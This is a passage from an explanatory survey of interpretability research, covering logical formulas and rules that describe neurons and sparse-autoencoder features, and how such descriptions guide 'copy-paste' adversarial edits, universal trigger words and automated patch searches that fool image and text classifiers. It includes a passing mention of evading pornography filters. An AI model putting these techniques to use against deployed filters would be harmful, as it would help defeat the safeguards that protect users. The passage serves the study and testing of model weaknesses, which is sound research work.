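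The patterns were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two kinds of ordinary description. They were also more stable. When the researchers described the same feature five times, each time from a different random sample of the text that activates it, the patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for one kind of ordinary description and 0% for the other. The patterns still differed in most repeats, though identical wording is a strict standard. A similar repeat test would show whether the unique formulas of image units mean anything.

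Because the parts of each pattern can be counted, Boggust and colleagues could also compare layers. They described 1,000 features per layer and found that describing features in later layers takes more elements, with fewer lexemes and more fields. This agrees with the falling scores of the token graphs, which have no equivalent of a field.

To test whether people understand the patterns, the researchers asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of 12 features and write, for each feature, three phrases that should activate it and one that should narrowly fail to. For 9 of the 12 features, participants separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with patterns as with ordinary descriptions. The ordinary description of a feature for "expected to" added a remark about anticipating future events, which led one participant to expect that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate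 the feature, but it did so strongly. In two cases the ordinary description was clearly better. The pattern for days of the week led people to write single words like "Monday", while the feature responds mostly to days within full sentences. The patterns and ordinary descriptions were accurate for all 12 features, so the study doesn't show what happens when a description is wrong.

Polysemantic features remain difficult to explain. An alternation can join two unrelated things, as in "clothing or Ernest", but for a feature that responds to many things, it becomes a long list of unrelated tokens.

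### Rules that include a causal NOT

The descriptions so far are of the text that activates a unit or feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived rules from the network's weights. They studied the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. An attention head is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

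The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head and explained the resulting output features in terms of features of the head's input. At position t, the activation of an output feature is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, v_j\Big)$$

Here f_j(x_i) is the activation of input feature j at position i, and v_j is that feature's value score, which is positive if feature j raises the output feature and negative if it lowers it. The attention a_{t,i} determines how much position i counts. It depends on how well the features at positions t and i match, and it sums to 1 over all positions i.

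An output feature becomes active if the current token attends to an earlier one with a positive value score. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature fires at "then" when "If" came earlier. A feature usually has several such rules, and its description joins them with OR.

The researchers report that roughly 100 rules are enough to describe most features well. This is far more than the three or ten concepts in a formula, and a reader would struggle to understand an OR of 100 terms. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 text passages that activate a feature most from 100 passages that don't activate it at all. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well.

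An earlier token can also suppress a feature if it attracts attention but has a negative value score. The researchers call this an absence rule. In an invented example, one key token has a value score of 2 for a feature. If that token gets 80% of the attention and the rest has no effect, the activation is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If a distracting token with a value score of −0.2 is added, drawing 75% of the attention and leaving the key token with 20%, the activation falls to 0.2 × 2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25.

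One feature fires at the end of web addresses, when "://" came earlier and the current token is "com". Its activation drops if "twitter" appears in the text. A formula for this feature might be "web address AND NOT twitter". The NOT in this formula has the causal meaning that the patch test of Hesse and colleagues failed to find in image formulas.

Friedman and colleagues tested the causal claim by putting one to four copies of a distracting word in front of text that activates a feature. For first-layer features, average activation fell further with each copy. Some of this fall could be due to dilution, since any added word takes a share of the attention. Adding neutral words to the same text would show how much of the fall dilution explains.

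It is unclear how common absence rules are, because the paper's abstract gives the share of features with such a rule as over a fourth, its introduction as over a third, and its results as a majority. Natural text would often not reveal these rules, since only 5 to 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distracting feature. A formula search might therefore miss a suppressing word for lack of examples, whereas the weights show it directly.

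The researchers also found a few features that depend on counting. One of them tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times. A formula can't capture this if its concepts record only whether a word is present.

### Combining features instead of concepts

A formula combines concepts until they match one unit. One can also work from the other side and combine units or features until they match one concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both as the same problem of matching sets of inputs. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of inputs on which two features fire, and the Cs are sets that people have labelled, the two approaches look for matches like these:

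$$N_1 \approx (C_1 \cup C_2) \setminus C_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_1 \cap N_2 \approx C$$

The formula on the left, "(C₁ OR C₂) AND NOT C₃", describes a single feature. On the right, AND joins two features, and their combination has a single description.

The researchers tested this on 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary, each placed in a short prompt about first letters. To describe a set of tokens, they gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a sample of 30 tokens from inside the set and 30 from outside it, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only the rule and a new sample of tokens, and asked it to pick out the tokens that matched.

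Zhang and colleagues started with single features. Of 150 chosen at random, 79% got a rule, and the model found no clear pattern in the rest. Only 26% of the 150 had a rule that reached a balanced accuracy of at least 75% on new tokens, where guessing gives 50%, so about two-thirds of the rules failed. The researchers found that a rule usually describes only the core of what a feature responds to.

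The researchers then took 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five or ten times as often as chance would predict. For each pair, they looked for rules for three sets of tokens:

| Set of tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Both features fire (A AND B) | 31% of the rules have an F1 above 0.7 |
| Only one fires (A AND NOT B, or B AND NOT A) | 1–4% have an F1 above 0.7, and balanced accuracy is at chance (0.50) |

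F1 combines precision and recall, and it converts directly to IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an IoU of 0.54. This is several times the average for image formulas, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

A language model sorted the 37 well-described intersections into three kinds. In 14 of them, the shared tokens have the meaning one would expect. For example, a feature for ancient peoples and places, such as "Mesopotamia", and a feature for words meaning "old", such as "archaic", both fire on words about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In another 16, the intersection covers only part of what the features have in common. The remaining seven are more surprising. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of sorting and arranging both fire on verbs meaning "add", "insert" or "delete",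 which one would not predict from either feature. The language model's judgement of whether an intersection captured the shared meaning did not predict how well the rule did on new tokens.

The rules for differences between features ("A AND NOT B") accepted only 27% of the tokens they were supposed to describe, but 34–41% of the tokens on which both features fire, which they should have rejected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the intersection usually contains the most typical tokens of both features, leaving the less typical ones in the difference. Geometry alone doesn't explain this, because in the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so "A AND NOT B" defines a region as simple in shape as "A AND B". The feature pairs were chosen because they often fire together, and differences between other features might be easier to describe.

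The figure of 31% is probably too high, because the new samples contain a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions, which favours rules that are too broad. For a feature that roughly tracks the letter "b", a rule scored 0.93 on a new sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. When the researchers applied the rules for the 37 intersections to a separate set of tokens, on average only 41% of the tokens a rule accepted were in its intersection.

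Combining features also helps to match combinations of human concepts. For example, no single feature matches "starts with this letter and follows a space" well. In four of five sparse autoencoders, the best single feature reached an F1 of 0.31 to 0.47, while the intersection of a letter feature and a space feature reached 0.53 to 0.71. In the fifth, where many more features fire at once, the intersection reached only 0.20.

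One part of the study nearly tests a formula in the original sense. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the feature that fires on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of those that start with the letter. These features rarely match the letter itself. The one for "b" also fires for "getBean" and "listBox". They concluded that such a feature responds to the letter near the start of a token, so they tried the description "the letter is among the first two", which is an OR of two concepts. It fitted no better than several alternatives, including a rule written by Claude, and all had a typical F1 between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

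All these results come from single tokens in one kind of prompt. A feature whose role is only clear in full sentences would look meaningless in this test, so some features that failed may have clear descriptions in ordinary text.

Other recent work also puts logic on the model's side:

- *ActivationReasoning* (2025) applies logical rules to features while a model is running. If the features for "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active, a rule adds the concept "Golden Gate Bridge".
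- *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) turns each unit into a yes/no statement by comparing its activation with a cut-off, and joins these statements with AND, OR and NOT to predict which class the network assigns to an input.
- *WASD* (2026) looks for a set of units whose activations, joined with AND, are sufficient for a language model to keep producing a certain output when the prompt changes slightly.

These rules can explain or control what a model does, but they either assume the meaning of their parts or leave it unspecified. A NEUROLOGIC rule that refers to unit 483 is only as readable as that unit's description, so each unit in the rule would still need a formula or some other explanation.

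The data needed to test formulas directly on a transformer already exist. Zhang and colleagues labelled their tokens with 1,628 concepts, including letters, prefixes, capital letters and word lists such as weekdays and months. A beam search with ten formulas and three connectives would score about 49,000 candidates per round, not many more than for the image classifier, and each mask would be a list of tokens. Scoring the resulting formulas on tokens not used in the search would show whether they describe features better than the rules Claude wrote.

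## Copy-paste inputs that change a classifier's answer

If a formula describes what makes a unit fire, people should be able to use it to change the classifier's answer. Suppose a unit supports the answer "clean room" and its formula includes igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor might then make the classifier answer "clean room". Mu and Andreas tried such edits on both of their classifiers and called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong.

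### From a formula to an edited input

The layers that Mu and Andreas explained come directly before the output, so each unit has one fixed weight for each class. They used these weights to design their edits:

1. Choose a class, such as "clean room".
2. Find the units with the largest weights for that class.
3. Read the formulas of these units.
4. Look for a term that should have nothing to do with the class, such as "igloo".
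5. Add the thing it names to an input from another class, or take away something the class depends on, and see whether the answer changes.

Mu and Andreas targeted units whose formulas included concepts unrelated to the class or reflected a misleading correlation. Many units have no such term in their formulas. For example, several of the units with large weights for "swimming hole" respond to water, foliage and rivers, as one would hope.

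The weights also determine how much one unit can do. ResNet-18 averages each unit's activation map over its 49 positions before the final step, so the score of class c is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$$

where ā_k is the average activation of unit k, w is its weight for the class and b is a constant. An edit that should move the answer from class o to class t has to close the gap between their scores. The gap changes by

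$$\Delta(z_t - z_o) = \sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{o,k})\,\Delta \bar a_k$$

The sum runs over all 512 units, but the formula describes only one of them. Suppose an invented igloo unit has a weight of 0.5 for "clean room" and 0.1 for "corridor". If a pasted igloo covers 9 of the 49 positions and raises the unit's activation there from 0 to 6, the average activation rises by 1.10, and the gap between the two classes narrows by 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44. If "corridor" was ahead by 1.5, other units must make up the remaining 1.06.

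In the best-known adversarial examples, an attacker uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel, to find a tiny change to many pixels at once. People can't see the change, which usually looks like random noise when magnified. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that people learn little from such noise beyond the fact that the network can fail. A copy-paste edit, by contrast, is visible, and anyone with the formula and an image editor can make one. The technique has a precedent outside research, where people have evaded pornography filters by inserting other pictures into the images.

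### Four edited photographs

Mu and Andreas present four image cases:

| Original picture | Edit | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| swimming hole | water recoloured blue | grotto |
| corridor | igloo pasted in | clean room |
| street | cradle pasted in | fire escape |
| forest path | laundry machines pasted in | viaduct |

Turning the water blue should weaken the original answer, "swimming hole", because unit 483, whose formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", has a large weight for that class. The formula doesn't show which class will replace it, so "grotto" could only be found by trying the edit. The other three edits push the classifier towards a class chosen in advance, which is a stricter test because a Places365 classifier has 364 wrong answers available.

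The cradle probably comes from the formula for the vertical rails unit, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The mistake is more reasonable than it looks, because rails are a sensible clue to a fire escape.

Mu and Andreas also tested the edited pictures on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. The blue water led to "grotto" in several networks, which they take as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo produced "clean room" only in the ResNet-18 whose units they had explained, so they regard that mistake as specific to that model.

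The networks have different designs but learned from the same photographs, so a mistake they share probably comes from the photographs. Grottoes in the training set may have bluer water than swimming holes. Colour would then be real evidence, and the networks' only error would be relying on it too much. Comparing the colour of the water in the training pictures of the two classes would test this. Another possible explanation is that convolutional networks give a lot of weight to colour whatever photographs they learn from.

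The igloo result is harder to interpret because the other networks may have learned no link between igloos and clean rooms, or a link too weak for this picture to reveal. Comparing each network's score for "clean room" before and after the edit would help to decide, since a weak link would raise the score without changing the answer. Training ResNet-18 again from different random starting weights would also help. If the new network no longer made the mistake, the mistake would almost certainly be an accident of one training run.

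Mu and Andreas then varied the size and position of the three pasted objects. When an object was too small, the answer usually didn't change. Above that size, the igloo changed the answer quite reliably and the cradle less reliably. The laundry machines sometimes changed it to "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct", a different class but a very similar-looking structure.

The object's size matters because of the averaging. If the invented igloo covered 4 positions instead of 9, it would close the gap by only 0.20. Averaging also gives every position equal weight, so moving an object should make little difference if the units respond to the object alone. If position matters, the surroundings must also affect the answer. The object may hide a different part of the street in each place, or the units may respond to it differently depending on what is next to it.

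### Four edited sentence pairs

Mu and Andreas changed a few words in the sentence-pair classifier's inputs, guided by the units that relied on shortcuts. In all four cases, the correct answer becomes "neutral", but the classifier gives a different answer.

| Unit | Edit | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | The hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
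| 133 | A hypothesis about women sitting around a table gains "near a couch" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 15 | The premise no longer mentions that a woman is reaching into a golf hole; the hypothesis has her sitting down | contradiction → neutral | contradiction (unchanged) |
| 941 | People in the premise sit in a pool instead of a station; the hypothesis has them inside and not standing | entailment → neutral | entailment (unchanged) |

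A single unit has far more influence here than in the image classifier, because the network doesn't average the unit's activation over positions. In one pair, unit 15 alone multiplied the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 180. Unit 133's weights for the two answers differ even more than unit 15's (by 0.213, against 0.169).

The edits for units 15 and 941 instead keep the suspicious word in the hypothesis and change the premise, so that the correct label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. This could happen because the classifier relies on "sitting" without using the premise, but classifiers also often keep their answer when a few words change. A useful control would shorten the golf premise in the same way but pair it with a hypothesis that doesn't contain "sitting", such as one in which the woman is looking up at the sky. If the classifier's answer then changed to "neutral",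 that would show it can detect the missing clause, and "sitting" would be the likely reason it failed to do so before.

"Nobody" was already known to have this effect. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for single words that push a model towards a wrong answer when placed in front of any hypothesis. Their search uses gradients, rather than descriptions of units, to estimate which word would most raise the probability of the target answer over a batch of premise-hypothesis pairs. It then tries the best candidates and repeats.

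Putting "nobody" in front cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three SNLI models tested. The search for such words used only two of these models, so the effect transferred to the third. One of the models classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The words that lowered accuracy most on neutral pairs included "sleeping", which is in the formula for unit 15.

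The single "nobody" pair is therefore typical of how SNLI models behave, though there is no comparable published figure for "couch". Hand editing can show a mistake more clearly than the automatic search. "Nobody the ladies are cooking" isn't a proper sentence, and a person might well read it as a contradiction, so some of the 99.43% may not be clear mistakes. The hand-edited "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" is easy to understand and doesn't contradict a premise in which three women prepare a meal.

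The role of the training data is also clearer for sentences than for images. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) describes further training on sentence pairs in which the trigger words occur equally often with every answer. The model became more resistant to the triggers, as expected if it had learned the link between "nobody" and contradiction from the original data. An equivalent experiment for blue water would add recoloured photographs of swimming holes and grottoes to the training set.

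### Whether a successful edit confirms the formula

Mu and Andreas chose their eight cases by hand. They don't report a success rate, how many edits they tried, or any control edits, such as pasting in an object of the same size that isn't in the formula.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If one edit in twenty worked for reasons unrelated to the formula, someone who tried 80 would expect to find four good examples. An experiment on film reviews illustrates how far selection alone can go. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, sampled words at random and kept those that did the most damage to a sentiment classifier. Three words chosen in this way cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%, almost as low as the 9% from a gradient search. The obvious guess "bad bad bad" only brought it down to 38%. (The selected words were "pointless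 sooooo lifeless", so the classifier had some excuse.)

Chance is unlikely to explain the igloo, though, unless Mu and Andreas tried many objects. In Hesse and colleagues' test, eight random patches changed only 8% of ResNet-50's correct answers. That figure counts changes to any class, so changes to one particular class would be much rarer.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the igloo changes the classifier's answer because it is white. Clean rooms tend to be white too, so a refrigerator or a bathtub might have the same effect. The most informative control would be an object of similar colour and size that is not in the formula.

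Even a reliable edit supports the formula only indirectly. The igloo has to activate the unit, the unit has to raise the score for "clean room", and that rise has to change the answer. The weight guarantees that a more active unit raises the score. Mu and Andreas report the classifier's answers but not the unit's activation before and after the edit, so the first and third steps are unconfirmed. The igloo may act mainly through other units, or it may hide the part of the picture that identified the corridor.

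The printed formula for unit 39 may be missing a NOT before "nobody", as the unit's high IoU suggests. If so, the unit stops firing when the word appears. When active, the unit pushes the classifier towards contradiction over entailment, so switching it off should have made contradiction less likely. Yet the classifier changed its answer to contradiction, so other units would have to have outweighed the effect of unit 39.

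*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises the same objection to interventions in general, arguing that a change in the model's final decision can't establish that a description matches what a unit does. A more direct test measures the unit itself. *LINE* (2026) uses an image-editing model to remove the object named in a unit's label, leaving the rest of the scene in place, and records how far the unit's activation drops. For the igloo, one would compare the unit's activation with and without it. One could then keep the igloo in the picture but hold the unit at the value it had without the igloo. If the classifier still answered "clean room", it didn't need that unit to make the mistake.

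Failed edits are also hard to interpret. A formula may describe the unit correctly even if the answer stays the same, because the original class's score may have been too far ahead. Reporting the change in both classes' scores would show small effects that reporting only whether the answer changed would miss.

### Finding patches without formulas

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues later looked for copy-paste inputs in a different way, starting with synthetic patches. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 mistake one class for another. Because the patches come from a generator, they contain recognisable shapes and colours, which a person then inspects for anything that resembles a real object. The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, which suggested traffic lights. When the researchers pasted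 a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

Casper and colleagues report more about their attempts than Mu and Andreas do. They tried at most ten natural patches for all but one of their combinations of classes. But they show only the 6 of 50 pictures in which confidence in the wrong class rose most, and they describe this part of their work as a proof of concept.

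Their tests of synthetic patches also provide a useful baseline. When they pasted small pictures of a randomly chosen target class into other photographs, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. Since even a real picture of the target usually doesn't change the answer, it is more impressive when a pasted traffic light does.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, works as follows for a given pair of classes:

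1. Generate synthetic patches that make the network mistake the original class for the target.
2. Record the activations of the network's last hidden layer for these patches and for about 265,000 natural images.
3. Take the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers.
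4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the original class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the confidence in the target most.

They ran the search on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for classes the network already tended to confuse and for pairs of one clothing class and one traffic class.

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
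| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with at least one success on at least one picture | 4,999 | 87 |

The figure of 87 pairs out of 100 overstates how well the patches work, because a pair counted if just one of its 500 combinations of ten patches and 50 pictures succeeded. Only one of the 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the pictures. Natural patches can therefore cause mistakes between very different classes, but they seldom do so reliably. Mu and Andreas's change from a corridor to a clean room may be easier to cause, since both are indoor spaces.

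For similar classes, Casper and colleagues ran a control with patches cut from pictures of the target class and screened at the same rate. These succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the patches from the search. The search therefore comes fairly close to pasting in the target itself, using pictures that mostly show something else. The filter missed a few that resemble the target, such as African elephants that made the network answer "Indian elephant". A second control, taking the ten best patches from 300 random pictures, would measure how much the similarity step contributes.

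The mistakes fall into the same two groups that Mu and Andreas described. Some seem to come from the training data, as when a cat makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton. Others seem to come from the way this network represents images, as when black and white birds make it answer "killer whale" or red cars make it answer "fiddler crab". The search also reproduced all nine earlier copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. The nine don't include Mu and Andreas's cases, because their networks were trained on Places365.

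A search can find such patches without formulas, but formulas have the advantage of using words. SNAFUE returns ten pictures, and a person has to work out what they have in common. For one pair of dog breeds, the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered. When they used two AI models to summarise the pictures, the models identified the cats but missed that the birds were black and white. A formula gives the reader a specific term to test, though the term may be wrong, like "cradle" for vertical rails.

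A formula also identifies a unit, which gives an engineer a place to start repairs, such as lowering the igloo unit's weight for "clean room". The concepts in a formula don't have to occur together in the dataset, so ADE20K has to include pictures of igloos and of corridors, but not of an igloo in a corridor.

Some evidence counts against starting from single units. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in image classifiers, such as answering "cicada" whenever a picture contained a fork. They compared nine methods that generate or select pictures meant to reveal each fault's trigger. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

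One method that Casper and colleagues tested resembled the first steps of making a copy-paste input. They doubled the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer, found the ten units that most pushed the classifier toward the faulty answer, and generated pictures that activate them. These pictures were less helpful to people trying to identify the trigger than pictures generated directly for the faulty answer. Casper and colleagues think that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many units, each of which also responds to irrelevant things. Even with the best methods, including SNAFUE, people identified the right trigger less than half the time.

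The benchmark didn't include formulas, and nobody seems to have compared them directly with a search. The comparison would take little compute. One could paste an example of each of the 1,105 concepts into 50 pictures of corridors, classify the resulting images (about 55,000), and record how often the answer becomes "clean room". The concepts named in the formulas of the most heavily weighted units should succeed more often than the rest. This experiment would provide both the missing success rate and the missing control.

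### Later tests with controls

CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes each neuron with a weighted list of words. The researchers work out the words from what the neuron adds to the model's output through later attention layers. Many lists contain unrelated things, such as yachts and cars, and they used these overlaps to fool the model.

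For a pair of classes, they chose the 100 units that contribute most to telling the two apart and took the 25 words with the highest combined scores. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes that included the true class and some of these words, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed pictures that lacked the true class or showed the wrong one. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified, together with three controls:

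| True class → wrong class | Words from random units | Words from another measure of unit effects | Words closest in meaning to the class difference | Words from the chosen units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

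The chosen units did best in every row, with an average of 9.7 pictures against 0.6 for random units. The comparison with words of similar meaning matters more because it tests whether looking inside the model is worth the effort. Those words fooled CLIP with an average of 2.1 pictures, so the units' descriptions evidently contain information that the meaning of the class names doesn't. For birds and frogs, the advantage is small compared with the variation between repeats. The method also fails for about nine pictures in ten, so a handful of successful examples can make it look more reliable than it is.

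More recent work uses edits to check an explanation before accepting it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model investigate what an image model relies on. The agent forms a hypothesis, generates or edits pictures to test it, and draws a conclusion. It then predicts which new pictures will get high and low scores, and starts another round if the predictions fail. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

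To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. They evaluate an explanation by generating 10 pictures that should score high if it is right and 10 that should score low, then counting the correct predictions. Mu and Andreas's edits could be evaluated the same way, with the pictures predicted to score low as controls.

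Ten additional models depended on two attributes. Five needed both (AND), like a detector for benches that are wooden and on a beach, and five needed either one (OR). The agent identified both attributes in four of the five AND models but in only one of the five OR models. The researchers think it tends to stop once it has found one attribute that works. A formula search doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps adding terms with OR as long as the IoU rises. Many of those terms will be weak, but an agent that edits pictures could test them one at a time and discard the ones that make no difference.
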